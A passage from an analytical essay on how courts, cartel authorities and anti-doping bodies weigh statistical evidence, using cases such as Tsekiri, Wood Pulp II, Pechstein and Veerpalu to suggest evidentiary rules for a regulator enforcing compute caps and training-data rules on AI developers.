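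DNA evidence is a good test of the reply because courts rely on it and its strength is largely statistical. The hardest cases are cold hits, in which the police find a suspect by searching a database and nothing else connects that person with the crime. Suppose that 60 million people could have left the sample and that one unrelated person in a million would match it. About 60 innocent people would then match, and the probability that the suspect is the source would be less than 2%. If only one unrelated person in a billion would match, the expected number of innocent matches would fall to 0.06 and the probability would rise to about 94%. Thomson makes a similar point with the example of a murderer whose appearance is so unusual that the description fits only one living person. Evidence about everyone who fits the description is then evidence about that particular person.

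English courts have become more willing to accept a DNA match as the only evidence. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal referred to earlier cases in which it had quashed convictions resting only on DNA from movable objects, such as a hat or a scarf. According to Crime Jottings' *When the only evidence is DNA* (2019), the court said in *Tsekiri* that if the match probability is about one in a billion, DNA on an object left at the scene can be enough for a case to answer, so that a jury may consider the case. Whether the evidence is sufficient still depends on the circumstances, since someone may, for example, have dropped a hat at the scene the day before the crime.

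Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, concludes from the DNA cases that common-law courts have no general rule against purely statistical proof and should judge each use on its merits. Philosophical accounts of such proof differ. Enoch and colleagues say that DNA evidence is usually sensitive, since the police would probably not have found the suspect's DNA if he were innocent. On Smith's account, a cold hit alone is not enough, because an innocent person can match by chance. He leaves open whether that counts against such convictions or against his own theory. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if cold hits fail Smith's test, virtually no other evidence used at trial can pass it. That is a serious objection to using the test as an absolute rule, but an enforcer can still usefully ask whether the accused could be innocent without anything unusual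 having happened.

### Three cases against an AI developer

Suppose an anonymous but reliable survey shows that 18 of 30 developers trained on a forbidden dataset, but not which ones. Each developer has a 60% probability of having committed a violation, above the preponderance threshold. If the regulator fined all 30, it would punish 12 innocent companies. All three accounts reject these fines. The survey result did not come from any particular developer's conduct, it would be almost the same if that developer had complied, and no special explanation would be needed if that developer turned out to be innocent. The fines would not deter violations either, because a developer would be fined whether or not it used the dataset. The survey is still a good reason to inspect all 30.

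Courts have occasionally used market shares to decide who pays damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug sue several manufacturers even though she could not identify which one had made the pills her mother took. Each manufacturer would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. This rule divides compensation among companies that all sold the drug, whereas a fine for a violation requires a finding that a particular company committed it.

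A penalty can also rest mainly on the industry's violation rate, and so on how a developer's rivals behaved, even when the case includes a test of that developer. Suppose a weak test, with a likelihood ratio of only 2, flags one of the 30 developers. The flag raises the odds of a violation from 1.5 to 3, and the probability from 60% to 75%, which is above the surveyed judges' average for clear and convincing evidence. In an industry where 2% of developers were in violation, the same flag would raise the probability to only about 4%.

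According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some scholars would judge evidence by its likelihood ratio instead of the posterior probability. They argue that a bare group statistic has a likelihood ratio of one, because a party could present it against any member of the group, whatever that person did. But the likelihood ratio alone would ignore low base rates, which protect compliant developers. A regulator could avoid both ignoring base rates and penalizing a developer on a group statistic alone by requiring a high posterior probability and a minimum likelihood ratio for the evidence about the developer itself.

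A planted marker is much better evidence. If a developer's model ranks a newspaper's hidden string first among 1,000 candidates, training on the newspaper's articles would explain the result, and a model not trained on them would seldom produce it. The evidence is therefore sensitive and causally linked to this developer's model. Smith's test is harder to pass, because some string has to rank first and it could be the hidden one by luck, as with a winning lottery ticket. If the newspaper tested 30 models that weren't trained on its articles, the chance of at least one false match would be about 3%, or 0.003% with a million candidate strings. A match also leaves open how the text got into the training data, as with a hat found at a crime scene.

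An estimate from a developer's own power use combines individual and group evidence. The electricity readings are individual evidence because they result from what the developer's chips did, and a smaller run would normally have used less. But the regulator often has to assume how efficiently the chips worked, and the usual range of 20% to 60% utilization is group evidence about the industry. The run on 5,000 chips stayed within the limit if utilization was below 29%, which would be quite ordinary, so a mistaken finding that it exceeded the limit would need no special explanation. If 30,000 such chips had been active for the same 80 days, staying within the limit would have required utilization below about 5%, and the developer would have needed faulty software, idle chips or other work that accounted for the electricity.

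| Evidence | Causal link to the developer's conduct? | Would it probably differ if the developer had complied? | Would an error call for an explanation? | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's violation rate | No | No | No | The group only |
| Planted marker in one model | Yes | Yes | Not always, since a match can be luck | This developer |
| Estimate from the developer's power use | Yes, for the electricity | Usually, but an inefficient lawful run can look the same | Only if compliance implies unusually low utilization | This developer's electricity, but the industry's utilization |

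The regulator can replace the industry's range with the utilization it measures when this developer repeats part of its training. The estimate would then be based entirely on facts about the developer.

### Why parallel prices do not prove a cartel

Competition authorities face a similar difficulty when rivals charge the same prices. An agreement to fix prices is illegal, but in a market with only a few sellers, each can watch the others and match their price increases without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and American and EU cartel law generally does not forbid it.

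Parallel prices are common among both guilty and innocent companies. Suppose, using invented rates, that they appear in 95% of markets with a cartel and in 60% of concentrated markets without one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so if 10% of such markets contain a cartel, parallel prices raise the probability of a cartel from 10% to only 15%. More observations of the same parallel prices would not help distinguish the two cases, because tacit collusion, in which companies match prices without an agreement, would explain them too.

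American courts therefore look for "plus factors", meaning additional evidence that makes an agreement more likely than independent decisions. In *Flat Glass* (2004), a federal appeals court listed three kinds:

- a motive to conspire
- conduct that would have been against each company's interest if it had acted alone, such as raising prices when demand was falling and factories stood idle
- evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings at which executives exchanged assurances about future prices

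The court warned that the first two often show only that the companies' decisions depend on one another, which is also true under tacit collusion. Evidence of communication is usually the most important.

Even a damaging message may not be enough to prove price fixing. In the *Text Messaging* case (2015), customers accused four American phone companies of fixing the price of text messages, and an executive at one of them had called its price increase collusive in an email. Judge Posner's court still ruled for the companies before trial. The email showed that the executive disliked the policy of following rivals' prices, but the customers had no adequate evidence that the companies had agreed to fix prices.

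A plaintiff in the United States must pass two tests before trial. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) governs the first, which applies to the complaint. Customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy were not enough, and that the complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable. The companies had an obvious innocent explanation, since each was a former monopolist and might have preferred to stay in its own territory.

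*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) applies later, when a judge decides whether the collected evidence justifies a trial. American television makers claimed that Japanese rivals had conspired for about 20 years to drive them out of the market by selling at a loss. The Supreme Court required evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the rivals had acted independently. It doubted that companies would accept losses for that long in the hope of monopoly profits that might never come. It also worried that mistaken findings would discourage companies from cutting prices, the chilling effect that Kaplow analyses.

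The EU's test for cases that depend on parallel conduct is stricter. In *Wood Pulp II* (1993), the European Commission had penalized producers from several countries for coordinating their prices, relying heavily on their announcements of similar prices at about the same time each quarter. The Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. It appointed its own economic experts, who found that the structure of the market could explain the prices better. Customers had wanted early announcements, and news of each price spread quickly. The Court annulled the main findings of price coordination.

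In a distillation case, similar phrasing in two AI models' outputs is like parallel prices in a cartel case. Records of fraudulent accounts, or a message telling engineers to use the copied answers, would be plus factors. Under the *Wood Pulp II* test, an enforcer with only the similar phrasing would lose, because shared training data is another plausible explanation.

### What a company must rebut

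*Eturas* (2016) concerned a Lithuanian online booking system used by many travel agencies. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message saying it would limit discounts to 3%, then changed the software to do so. Lithuania's competition authority penalized 30 agencies. Some agencies said they had never read the message.

The Court of Justice held that the presumption of innocence did not allow the authority to infer that an agency knew of the limit merely because the message had been sent. With other objective and consistent evidence, however, a court could presume that the agency knew, provided the agency could rebut the presumption without taking excessive or unrealistic steps. An agency that did know could still avoid liability, for example by showing that it had publicly objected, reported the plan to the authorities or systematically given larger discounts.

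The general statistic in that case would have been that most people read their messages. The Court required further evidence about each agency before that agency had to answer. An AI developer could be in a similar position if a supplier sent 30 companies a warning that a dataset was unlawful. Proof that the supplier sent the warning would not show that a particular developer knew. It would be reasonable to require an explanation from that developer if there were a record that one of its engineers opened the message, followed by a download of the dataset.

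### Cartel screens

Agencies look for cartels using screens, which are statistical tests for patterns of prices or bids that collusion tends to produce. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz et al., 2006) studied prices before and after a conspiracy to rig bids for frozen fish collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200%. Unusually steady prices can therefore be a warning sign of collusion, although stable costs can also produce them.

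Huber and Imhof tested a more elaborate screen in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019). They used Swiss construction tenders that they could classify as rigged or competitive. For each tender, they calculated statistics such as the spread of the bids and the gap between the two lowest. Models trained on some of the tenders classified more than 80% of the others correctly, though accuracy differed between rigged and competitive tenders. Requiring a higher predicted probability before flagging a tender reduced false positives but left more rigged tenders undetected.

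Suppose a screen correctly classifies 80% of rigged tenders and 80% of competitive ones, and that 10% of tenders are rigged. A flagged tender has only a 31% probability of being rigged. The error rates may also change from one market to another. In *Transnational Machine Learning with Screens for Flagging Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2022), Huber, Imhof and Ishii tried the method on a cartel in Okinawa, Japan. Models trained and tested on the Japanese tenders were right 88% to 97% of the time. Accuracy fell substantially when models were trained on Japanese tenders and tested on Swiss ones, or the reverse, because competitive Japanese tenders looked like rigged Swiss ones in some respects. A test for forbidden training data has the same problem when its comparison texts differ from the suspect ones.

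A 31% probability is too low for a fine but high enough for choosing which tenders to investigate. Screens also measure the effects of coordination, and tacit collusion can produce the same effects without an unlawful agreement. *Screening for Bid Rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2018) describes how a screen of Swiss road-building contracts picked out a group of suspicious companies with no earlier tip about collusion. Because of that result, the Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation, which gave it the chance to find evidence of an agreement, and it penalized the companies in 2016.

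### How leniency programs supply direct proof

Much of the direct proof in cartel cases comes from the participants. Under a leniency program, the first member to report a cartel and cooperate can avoid the fine entirely. The United States introduced such a program in 1978 and made it much more attractive in 1993 by guaranteeing immunity to the first qualifying company that reported before an investigation began. The EU also gives full immunity to the first company and reduces the fines of later ones that add valuable evidence.

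A company that reports its own cartel can avoid a large fine. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.9 billion for a cartel, and MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A company in MAN's position can provide emails, meeting notes and witnesses, which show an agreement directly rather than through an inference from prices. A member also has more reason to report before the others do if it expects the agency's statistical screens to detect the cartel.

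A company seeking immunity may exaggerate its rivals' guilt. In *JFE Engineering*, the EU court therefore held that one company's admission is not adequate proof against others if several of them dispute it, unless other evidence supports it. Price data can be part of that support, so a statistic too weak to prove an agreement may still help a court decide whether to believe a witness.

Leniency works less well against a developer that breaks a rule alone, because there is no partner that might confess first. But some violations involve several companies. A data broker may sell the same pirated collection to five developers, or a cloud provider may help a customer hide part of a training run. An enforcer could offer immunity to the first company to hand over invoices and messages. For a violation inside a single company, the nearest equivalent is to protect and reward employees who report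 it.

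## How anti-doping bodies punish on statistical evidence

Anti-doping bodies can ban an athlete for years on laboratory measurements alone, even when the substance measured is one that every human body produces. A cartel authority, by contrast, usually needs a message or a witness before it can fine anyone. Athletes have repeatedly challenged the statistics behind these bans before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne that hears appeals from most international sports.

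### The rules of proof

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which national agencies and sports federations apply. Article 3.1 requires them to prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. This standard is higher than a balance of probability and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so on the surveyed judges' figures it could fall anywhere between about 54% and 90%. A comment in the Code compares it with the standard most countries apply to professional misconduct. Panels must also bear in mind how serious the allegation is, whereas British civil courts no longer demand stronger proof for more serious allegations.

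An athlete who has to prove something usually has to do so only on a balance of probability. The Code presumes that accredited laboratories followed WADA's laboratory standard. To rebut this, the athlete must show that the laboratory probably departed from the standard and that the departure could reasonably have caused the positive result. If the athlete shows both, the anti-doping body must prove, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the departure did not cause the result.

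The Code also presumes that a test and its decision limits are scientifically valid if WADA approved them after consulting scientists, or if they went through peer review. Athletes can dispute this too, but they must first notify WADA, which may then join the case.

Under strict liability, an athlete with a banned substance in their body has broken the rule, whether or not they knew about it. Intent and carelessness affect only the length of the ban. Panels can therefore find a violation without deciding what anyone knew, the question that made the Volkswagen case so slow, and most disputes are about the measurement.

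A new Code takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026). It keeps the comfortable satisfaction standard, both presumptions and strict liability. A new comment rules out lie-detector results as scientific evidence. Under another, even a "fundamental" breach of procedure cannot invalidate a positive result unless the breach could reasonably have caused that result.

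The revised Article 3.1 also adds an exception to the athlete's lower standard of proof, for one of the rules on the length of bans. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of the draft, gives an example of a higher standard for athletes. Athletes who could not explain how certain substances entered their bodies would be banned for four years by default. In exceptional cases they could reduce the ban to three years, but only by meeting the comfortable satisfaction standard themselves.

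### The biological passport

Some doping leaves nothing foreign to find, such as a transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood. The Athlete Biological Passport looks for its effects instead, by tracking markers in an athlete's blood and urine over several years. Two of the blood markers are haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the percentage of red cells that are newly made, called reticulocytes. The OFF-score combines them:

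OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(reticulocyte %)

The hormone EPO makes the body produce more red cells, and when an athlete stops taking it, production drops below normal. An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes scores 90, while one with haemoglobin of 165 and 0.36% reticulocytes scores 129.

The passport's software calculates limits for each athlete, starting from population values and adjusting them with Bayes' rule after every test. Suppose that haemoglobin averages 150 among male athletes, that their personal averages have a standard deviation of 10, and that each man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. The range that contains 99% of clean first readings is

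150 ± 2.576 × √(10² + 5²), or 121 to 179

If an athlete's first four readings average 142, the software puts his personal average at about 142.5, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The range for his fifth reading is then

142.5 ± 2.576 × √(2.4² + 5²), or 128 to 157

A reading of 165 would be unremarkable in the first test but would be flagged in the fifth. The method works less well for someone who was already doping at the first test, because the limits are then based on doped values.

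At 99% specificity, one clean reading in 100 falls outside the range, so false flags accumulate as an athlete gives more samples. The steroid part of the passport monitors five ratios. If the ratios were independent, testing each at 99% specificity would falsely flag about 5% of clean samples. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* (Hopker, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score calculated from the ratios together.

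A flagged profile only starts an inquiry. The Athletics Integrity Unit tells athletes in *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained* that "there is no such thing as 'failing the ABP'". A specialist unit sends the profile, without the athlete's name, to an expert. If the expert thinks doping is likely, two more experts review the data. The case goes forward only if all three agree. They then confer and write a joint report. The athlete can offer an explanation, which the experts consider before any hearing. WADA set out this sequence in its 2021 rules on handling results, and the consultation draft for 2027 kept the same main steps.

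### What the experts add

The software calculates how unusual a profile would be for a clean athlete, but not how likely it would be for a doped one, which a likelihood ratio also requires. Experts can help assess the likelihood under doping by checking whether the markers changed as a particular drug would change them, and whether this happened just before a major race. They also look for innocent causes, such as illness, altitude training or a badly stored sample. According to the National Law Review, they may conclude that a profile is natural, shows a disease, suggests doping but needs more tests, or clearly shows doping. They can also receive profiles the software did not flag, for example after a tip.

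Suppose 50 of 1,000 athletes are doping, and the software flags 30% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag 24 or 25 athletes, of whom about 15, or 61%, would be doping. If three experts unanimously confirmed 60% of the flagged dopers but only 2% of the flagged clean athletes, 98% of the athletes they confirmed would be doping. The experts' error rates are invented. Measuring the real ones would require blind trials on profiles from people known to have doped and people known to be clean.

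The cycling federation once said that it assessed passports using principles similar to those of forensic science. Faber (2009) called that claim false and argued that anti-doping researchers should adopt forensic statistical standards. The objection is fair if experts report only that a profile is abnormal, without also considering how probable the profile would be if the athlete had doped.

Agreement among the three experts is weaker evidence than three separate opinions might suggest, because they study the same readings and have learned from the same research. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission describes a case in which three independent experts agreed that only blood doping could explain an athlete's anonymous profile. The athlete then produced academic research in response. Two of the experts dismissed it, but the third began to doubt the conclusion, and the athlete was not sanctioned.

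### Pechstein and the missing diagnosis

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, never failed a test for a banned substance. At a championship in February 2009, reticulocytes (immature red blood cells) made up about 3.5% of her red cells, above the normal upper limit of 2.4%. Eleven days later, the figure had fallen to 1.37%. The International Skating Union banned her for two years, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the ban that November in one of the first major cases to rest on indirect blood evidence.

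The panel reasoned by elimination. It found Pechstein's blood values abnormal both for the population and for her, decided that no inherited or acquired disease explained them, and concluded that she must have manipulated her blood. This reasoning resembles the *Wood Pulp II* test for parallel prices, and it can fail if an alternative explanation is missed. In 2010, German blood specialists diagnosed Pechstein with a mild inherited disorder that can raise reticulocytes. Swiss courts let the ban stand, but in 2015 an expert commission appointed by Germany's Olympic confederation concluded that her blood values did not prove doping.

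The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that CAS should have granted Pechstein a public hearing, but it rejected her complaint that the tribunal lacked independence. The court did not decide whether she had doped. The main lesson is that an enforcer should reopen a case if a new innocent explanation emerges, especially when the original finding depended on ruling such explanations out.

### Berry's criticism of untested tests

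Floyd Landis won the 2006 Tour de France but lost the title after a French laboratory reported synthetic testosterone in his urine. The statistician Berry (2008) argued in *The science of doping*, a commentary in Nature, that the evidence could not show whether Landis was guilty. The laboratory had supplied results for 139 samples it called negative and 27 it called positive. Nobody knew which of those athletes had doped, so the results could not show how often the test was wrong. Berry wanted laboratory staff to test samples whose true status only the researchers knew.

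Berry also accused anti-doping bodies of ignoring the number of tests they run. Landis gave eight pairs of samples during the Tour. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean samples, a clean rider would have a 34% chance of at least one false positive in eight tests. At a 1% rate, the chance would be 8% for that rider and 72% across the 126 or so pairs taken during the Tour, if all were clean. These rates are only illustrative, because Berry's complaint was that nobody had measured the true rate. His data came from Landis's defence team, but this calculation does not depend on them.

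Retesting a second bottle from the same urine does little to solve this problem. It can reveal a mislabelled bottle or a faulty instrument, but an athlete with unusual natural hormone levels will have them in both bottles.

An editorial in the same issue supported Berry's call for openness. Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008) replied in *Doping*, under a heading about "a paradigm shift" in testing. Sottas had helped develop the passport's statistical model, which sets individual limits instead of one limit for everybody. These limits take account of differences between athletes, but they also need validation.

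Landis admitted in 2010 that he had doped for years, though he still denied using testosterone in the 2006 Tour de France. His confession makes his positive test more believable but does not establish the test's false positive rate.

A much stricter limit can keep false positives rare even when many samples are tested. WADA set the limits for its growth hormone test so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples from clean athletes would exceed them. At exactly that rate, the chance of any false positive among 126 clean samples would be only 1.3%. But WADA then had to show that its limits achieved a rate that low.

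### How WADA set the growth hormone limits

A person's natural growth hormone level can vary as much as 500-fold, so the total amount is weak evidence of doping. The body releases several forms of the hormone, but the drug contains only one. The anti-doping test therefore measures the ratio of that form to the natural mixture. It uses two kits with different antibodies. An athlete violates the rule only if both kits give ratios above their limits in both the first (A) and second (B) samples.

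Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, exceeded all four limits in 2011. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years. His appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, led to the most detailed examination of a doping limit so far.

WADA had collected 300 samples in 2009, mostly from competitors at the athletics world championships. It removed samples with too little hormone to measure and analysed white and African athletes separately because their ratios differed. It then fitted a curve to each group's data and read off the ratio that only one clean athlete in 10,000 should exceed. Lognormal and gamma distributions both fitted the data, and WADA cautiously chose the lognormal, which gave higher limits. As a further precaution, it applied the African group's higher limits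 to everyone.

As a result, the limits for men depended on 45 samples for one kit and 48 for the other. The highest of 45 readings marks roughly the 98% point, so any estimate beyond that relied on the assumption that readings follow a lognormal curve. Even if that assumption was exactly right, chance variation in a sample of 45 could have produced a limit with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 350,000.

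### Why Veerpalu won

The panel accepted in March 2013 that the test itself was reliable and that the laboratory had done its work properly. But the ski federation also had to prove that the limits were right, and the panel found three flaws:

- WADA had not documented which samples it left out of its studies, or why. Leaving out high readings lowers a limit, so wrongly excluding clean athletes would make the test harsher.
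- The studies were too small, especially for kit 2. When WADA published the limits in 2010, it had only 142 usable male samples for that kit. A later study had 352.
- WADA's scientists first told the panel that they had used lognormal curves throughout. Six months after the hearing, they disclosed that they had switched to gamma curves for the two follow-up studies. The lognormal fitted the later data badly, but it would have given significantly higher limits.

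Veerpalu's lowest reading was 2.00 on kit 2, against a limit of 1.68. The panel could not rule out that a correct limit would be above 2.00, in which case he would have passed. It wrote that "many factors" tended to indicate that he had taken growth hormone, but it overturned the ban because the federation had not proved the limits reliable. The panel also did not accept the federation's argument that he had effectively confessed by retiring just before the world championships and delaying the second test.

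According to Owen's *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume*, the ruling suspended routine growth hormone testing for more than a year. WADA asked statisticians in Montreal and Paris to recalculate the limits. In *hGH isoform differential immunoassays applied to blood samples from athletes*, Hanley, Saarela and colleagues (2014) analysed 21,943 samples from 2009 to 2013. They excluded nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted their sanctions and kept three who were still appealing, however extreme their readings.

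| Male athletes | Kit 1 ratio | Kit 2 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Limit in 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu, A and B samples | 2.62 and 2.73 | 3.07 and 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz, A and B samples | 2.45 and 3.16 | 2.43 and 2.34 |
| Lallukka, A and B samples | 3.74 and 3.44 | 2.82 and 2.65 |

The new limit for kit 2 was 11% higher, so the panel had been right to doubt the old one. But all of Veerpalu's readings were also above the new limits, so he would probably have lost the case if the records had been better and the study larger.

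In February 2014, the Court of Arbitration for Sport found against the cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz, even though WADA had not yet published the revised limits. The court called his case "no borderline situation" and banned him for eight years because it was his second violation. His lowest kit 2 reading was 39% above the old limit, compared with 19% for Veerpalu. Uncertainty about a limit matters less when a reading exceeds it by a wide margin, which is also the reasoning behind a guard band.

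The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld the new limits in *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014). Two Finnish tribunals had cleared Lallukka, a skier, because of the Veerpalu ruling. CAS reversed them, citing the new study's size, documented exclusions and peer review. Lallukka objected that WADA was applying the 2014 limits retroactively to a sample from 2011. The panel replied that the rule forbids the drug, while the limits are only evidence of its use and can be updated. Lallukka also said he could not afford to substantiate his criticisms of the new study.

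The presumption of scientific validity entered the Code in 2015, after these cases had begun, as LawInSport's *CAS as the Guardian of the Validity of Anti-Doping Science?* explains. An athlete in Veerpalu's position would now normally have to show that the limits were unreliable, instead of the federation having to prove them reliable. This burden is reasonable when the limits have 20,000 published samples behind them, but much harder to defend when WADA has approved a limit that outsiders cannot reproduce.

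### What an AI regulator could adopt

An AI regulator could also separate the rule from the measurement. The law would set the compute limit, and the regulator would publish its estimation method, error rates and guard band as evidence, which it could revise when better data arrive. It should choose the statistical model and record every excluded training run before it brings a case. Veerpalu won largely because WADA explained its choice of model and its data exclusions late and inconsistently.

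A reference population will be much harder to obtain. Suppose a regulator has 30 training runs of known size, assumes that its estimation errors follow a bell curve, and sets a threshold that should wrongly flag 1% of runs exactly at the limit. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Thirty runs are far too few to support a claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

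Human biology also changes slowly, so samples from 2009 still helped set limits in 2014. AI developers change their chips, number formats and training methods from year to year. Error rates measured on old runs may not apply to new ones, so the regulator would have to repeat the validation regularly.

Individual baselines could help with compute estimates. Suppose the developer with the 5,000 chips had completed six audited runs, with an average utilization of 38% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its latest run was within the limit only if utilization was below about 29%. If nothing else had changed, the chance of utilization that low would be about 1 in 200. But a new model design could easily lower utilization, and a developer could deliberately make its early runs inefficient to create a misleading baseline, much as an athlete can dope before the first test.

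Anonymous review would be difficult in an industry with perhaps 30 large developers. An expert could often identify the company from the number of chips or the size of the model, and many qualified experts work for its rivals or used to work for the company itself. A regulator could still test the experts on past cases with known answers and have them write separate opinions before they confer.

Strict liability suits a compute cap better than a ban on particular training data. A developer controls how long its chips run, but forbidden text can reach it through a supplier or a copied web page. Anti-doping bodies face the same problem with contaminated food supplements, and they deal with it by finding a violation but shortening or cancelling the athlete's suspension. The EU could not fine AI developers under strict liability today, because Article 101 of the AI Act requires intent or negligence.

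Athletes agree to give blood and urine as a condition of competing, and they can lose their eligibility for missing tests. AI developers have made no comparable agreement, so a regulator would need a law or a licence to get similar access. But a large developer can afford its own statisticians, and Lallukka could not, so requiring the developer to challenge a well-validated method is less harsh than it was for him.

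AI enforcers can also use some tests that need no reference population. A planted marker has a known false positive rate whatever model the developer builds. An inspector can re-run a disputed segment of training, while a doping laboratory cannot repeat an athlete's season without the drug.

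## Making developers keep records and carry part of the burden

In the case of the 5,000 chips, the regulator could not prove that the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP because it did not know how efficiently the chips had worked. A log of their utilization would settle the question. If the law requires developers to keep such a log, a developer without one has broken that rule, and the regulator can prove the violation without estimating the run's compute.

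Lawmakers have four main devices of this kind. Each lets the regulator prove an easier fact, and each invites a particular mistake.

| Device | What the regulator must prove | Working example | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep and hand over records | A record is missing | Missed tests in anti-doping | Punishing the disorganized |
| Separate offence for false or missing information | An answer was false or incomplete | Article 101 of the EU AI Act | Punishing honest errors, or setting the fine so low that silence pays |
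| Adverse inference | The developer refused to cooperate | Nuclear safeguards | Treating a developer that guards its secrets as guilty |
| Rebuttable presumption | A simpler fact that usually goes with the violation | The AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | Catching compliant developers that cannot prove their case |

### Record duties and missed tests

Providers of general-purpose models already have to document technical information about them, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The AI Office can ask for this documentation, which includes the training compute. A stricter rule could also require chip logs, the source of every dataset and the result of every safety evaluation. A developer that wanted to report only the best of 20 runs would then have to omit the other 19 from its records, and the chip logs might expose the omission.

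Anti-doping bodies punish missing information directly. Top athletes must say where they will be for one hour of each day. An athlete who is not there when a tester arrives has missed a test, and one who gives late or wrong details has committed a filing failure. Any three of these failures in twelve months count as a violation, which normally brings a two-year ban, even if nobody suspects the athlete of doping.

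Requiring three lapses before a penalty protects athletes who are merely forgetful. Suppose testers visit six times a year, an honest athlete misses 5% of visits, and a doper avoids half of them. A rule that punished a single lapse would penalize 26% of honest athletes each year. A three-lapse rule would penalize 0.2% of honest athletes and still catch 66% of dopers. An AI regulator could likewise request records at random times and penalize developers who repeatedly fail to produce them.

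Christian Coleman, the 2019 world champion over 100 metres, received a two-year ban for three such lapses. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cut it to 18 months, partly because a phone call from the tester, though not compulsory, would probably have brought him home in time. Regulators should send developers similar reminders, because a reminder takes little effort and removes an innocent explanation for a lapse.

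### Fines for false or missing answers

Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the main rules, and the Commission must again show intent or negligence. The Commission's procedural regulation also lets it reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false or incomplete information.

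Fines like this have worked in merger control. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said it could not reliably match user accounts across the two services, although its staff knew this was possible. The Commission did not have to show that the merger had harmed anyone.

Proving that a developer failed to answer is much easier than proving that it answered falsely. In the 5,000-chip case, proving that the declaration was false would require the same uncertain estimate as proving that the run was too large. The offence is most useful when the developer's own documents contradict each other or a log is missing.

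### How large the fine must be

A violator will withhold its records if silence costs less than the evidence in them. Take the developer with a turnover of €20 billion and a maximum fine of €600 million, and suppose that the regulator is auditing it after a violation. With full records, the regulator would prove the violation 95% of the time. Without them, it must rely on its test, which catches 30% of violators at the strict cutoff. Handing over the records therefore costs the developer €570 million on average, and staying silent costs €180 million. Silence stops paying when

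record fine ≥ (chance of a finding with records − chance without) × fine for the violation

which is (0.95 − 0.30) × €600 million, or €390 million. The record fine must be about two-thirds of the main one, whatever the size of the company.

This assumes that the regulator can add the two fines together. If the €600 million ceiling covered both, the record-keeping fine would add nothing when the regulator also proved the violation and imposed the maximum. The record-keeping fine would then have to be about €557 million.

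A court may reject a €390 million fine for a missing log, since Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. The fine would also hurt honest developers. If 2% of them lose their records by accident, the expected cost is €7.8 million per honest developer audited. Accepting nine in ten of their explanations cuts this to €0.8 million. But if a fifth of violators also have their explanations accepted, the fine must rise to €488 million to keep withholding the log unprofitable.

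Daily penalties are easier to justify, because the developer can stop them at any time by handing over the records. At €2 million a day, they would reach €390 million after 195 days. They don't help if the developer has already destroyed the records.

### Reading a refusal as evidence

In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit two sites at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The agency's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement without having to show that any plutonium was missing. It reported to the UN Security Council that it could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material. The inspectors' samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration, so the refusal was not the only evidence.

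A developer's refusal to hand over its logs is stronger evidence of a violation when compliant developers rarely refuse. Suppose 60% of violators and 10% of compliant developers would refuse, a likelihood ratio of 6. For a developer that has already failed the test in the first worked example, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 62% to 91%. With no other evidence and a base rate of 2%, a refusal raises the probability to only 11%, so it should not lead to a penalty on its own.

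If 40% of compliant developers would refuse for fear of leaks, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5, and the 62% probability would rise to only 71%. A regulator can therefore make a refusal stronger evidence by offering a secure way to comply, such as letting inspectors read the logs at the developer's site.

Adverse inferences also reduce the fine needed for missing records. If withholding the logs raised a violator's chance of a finding from 30% to 70%, a €150 million fine for missing records would be enough. Violators would then have more reason to forge records. Regulators can make forgery harder by having developers deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs during training. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the logs without revealing their contents.

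### Presumptions that a developer can rebut

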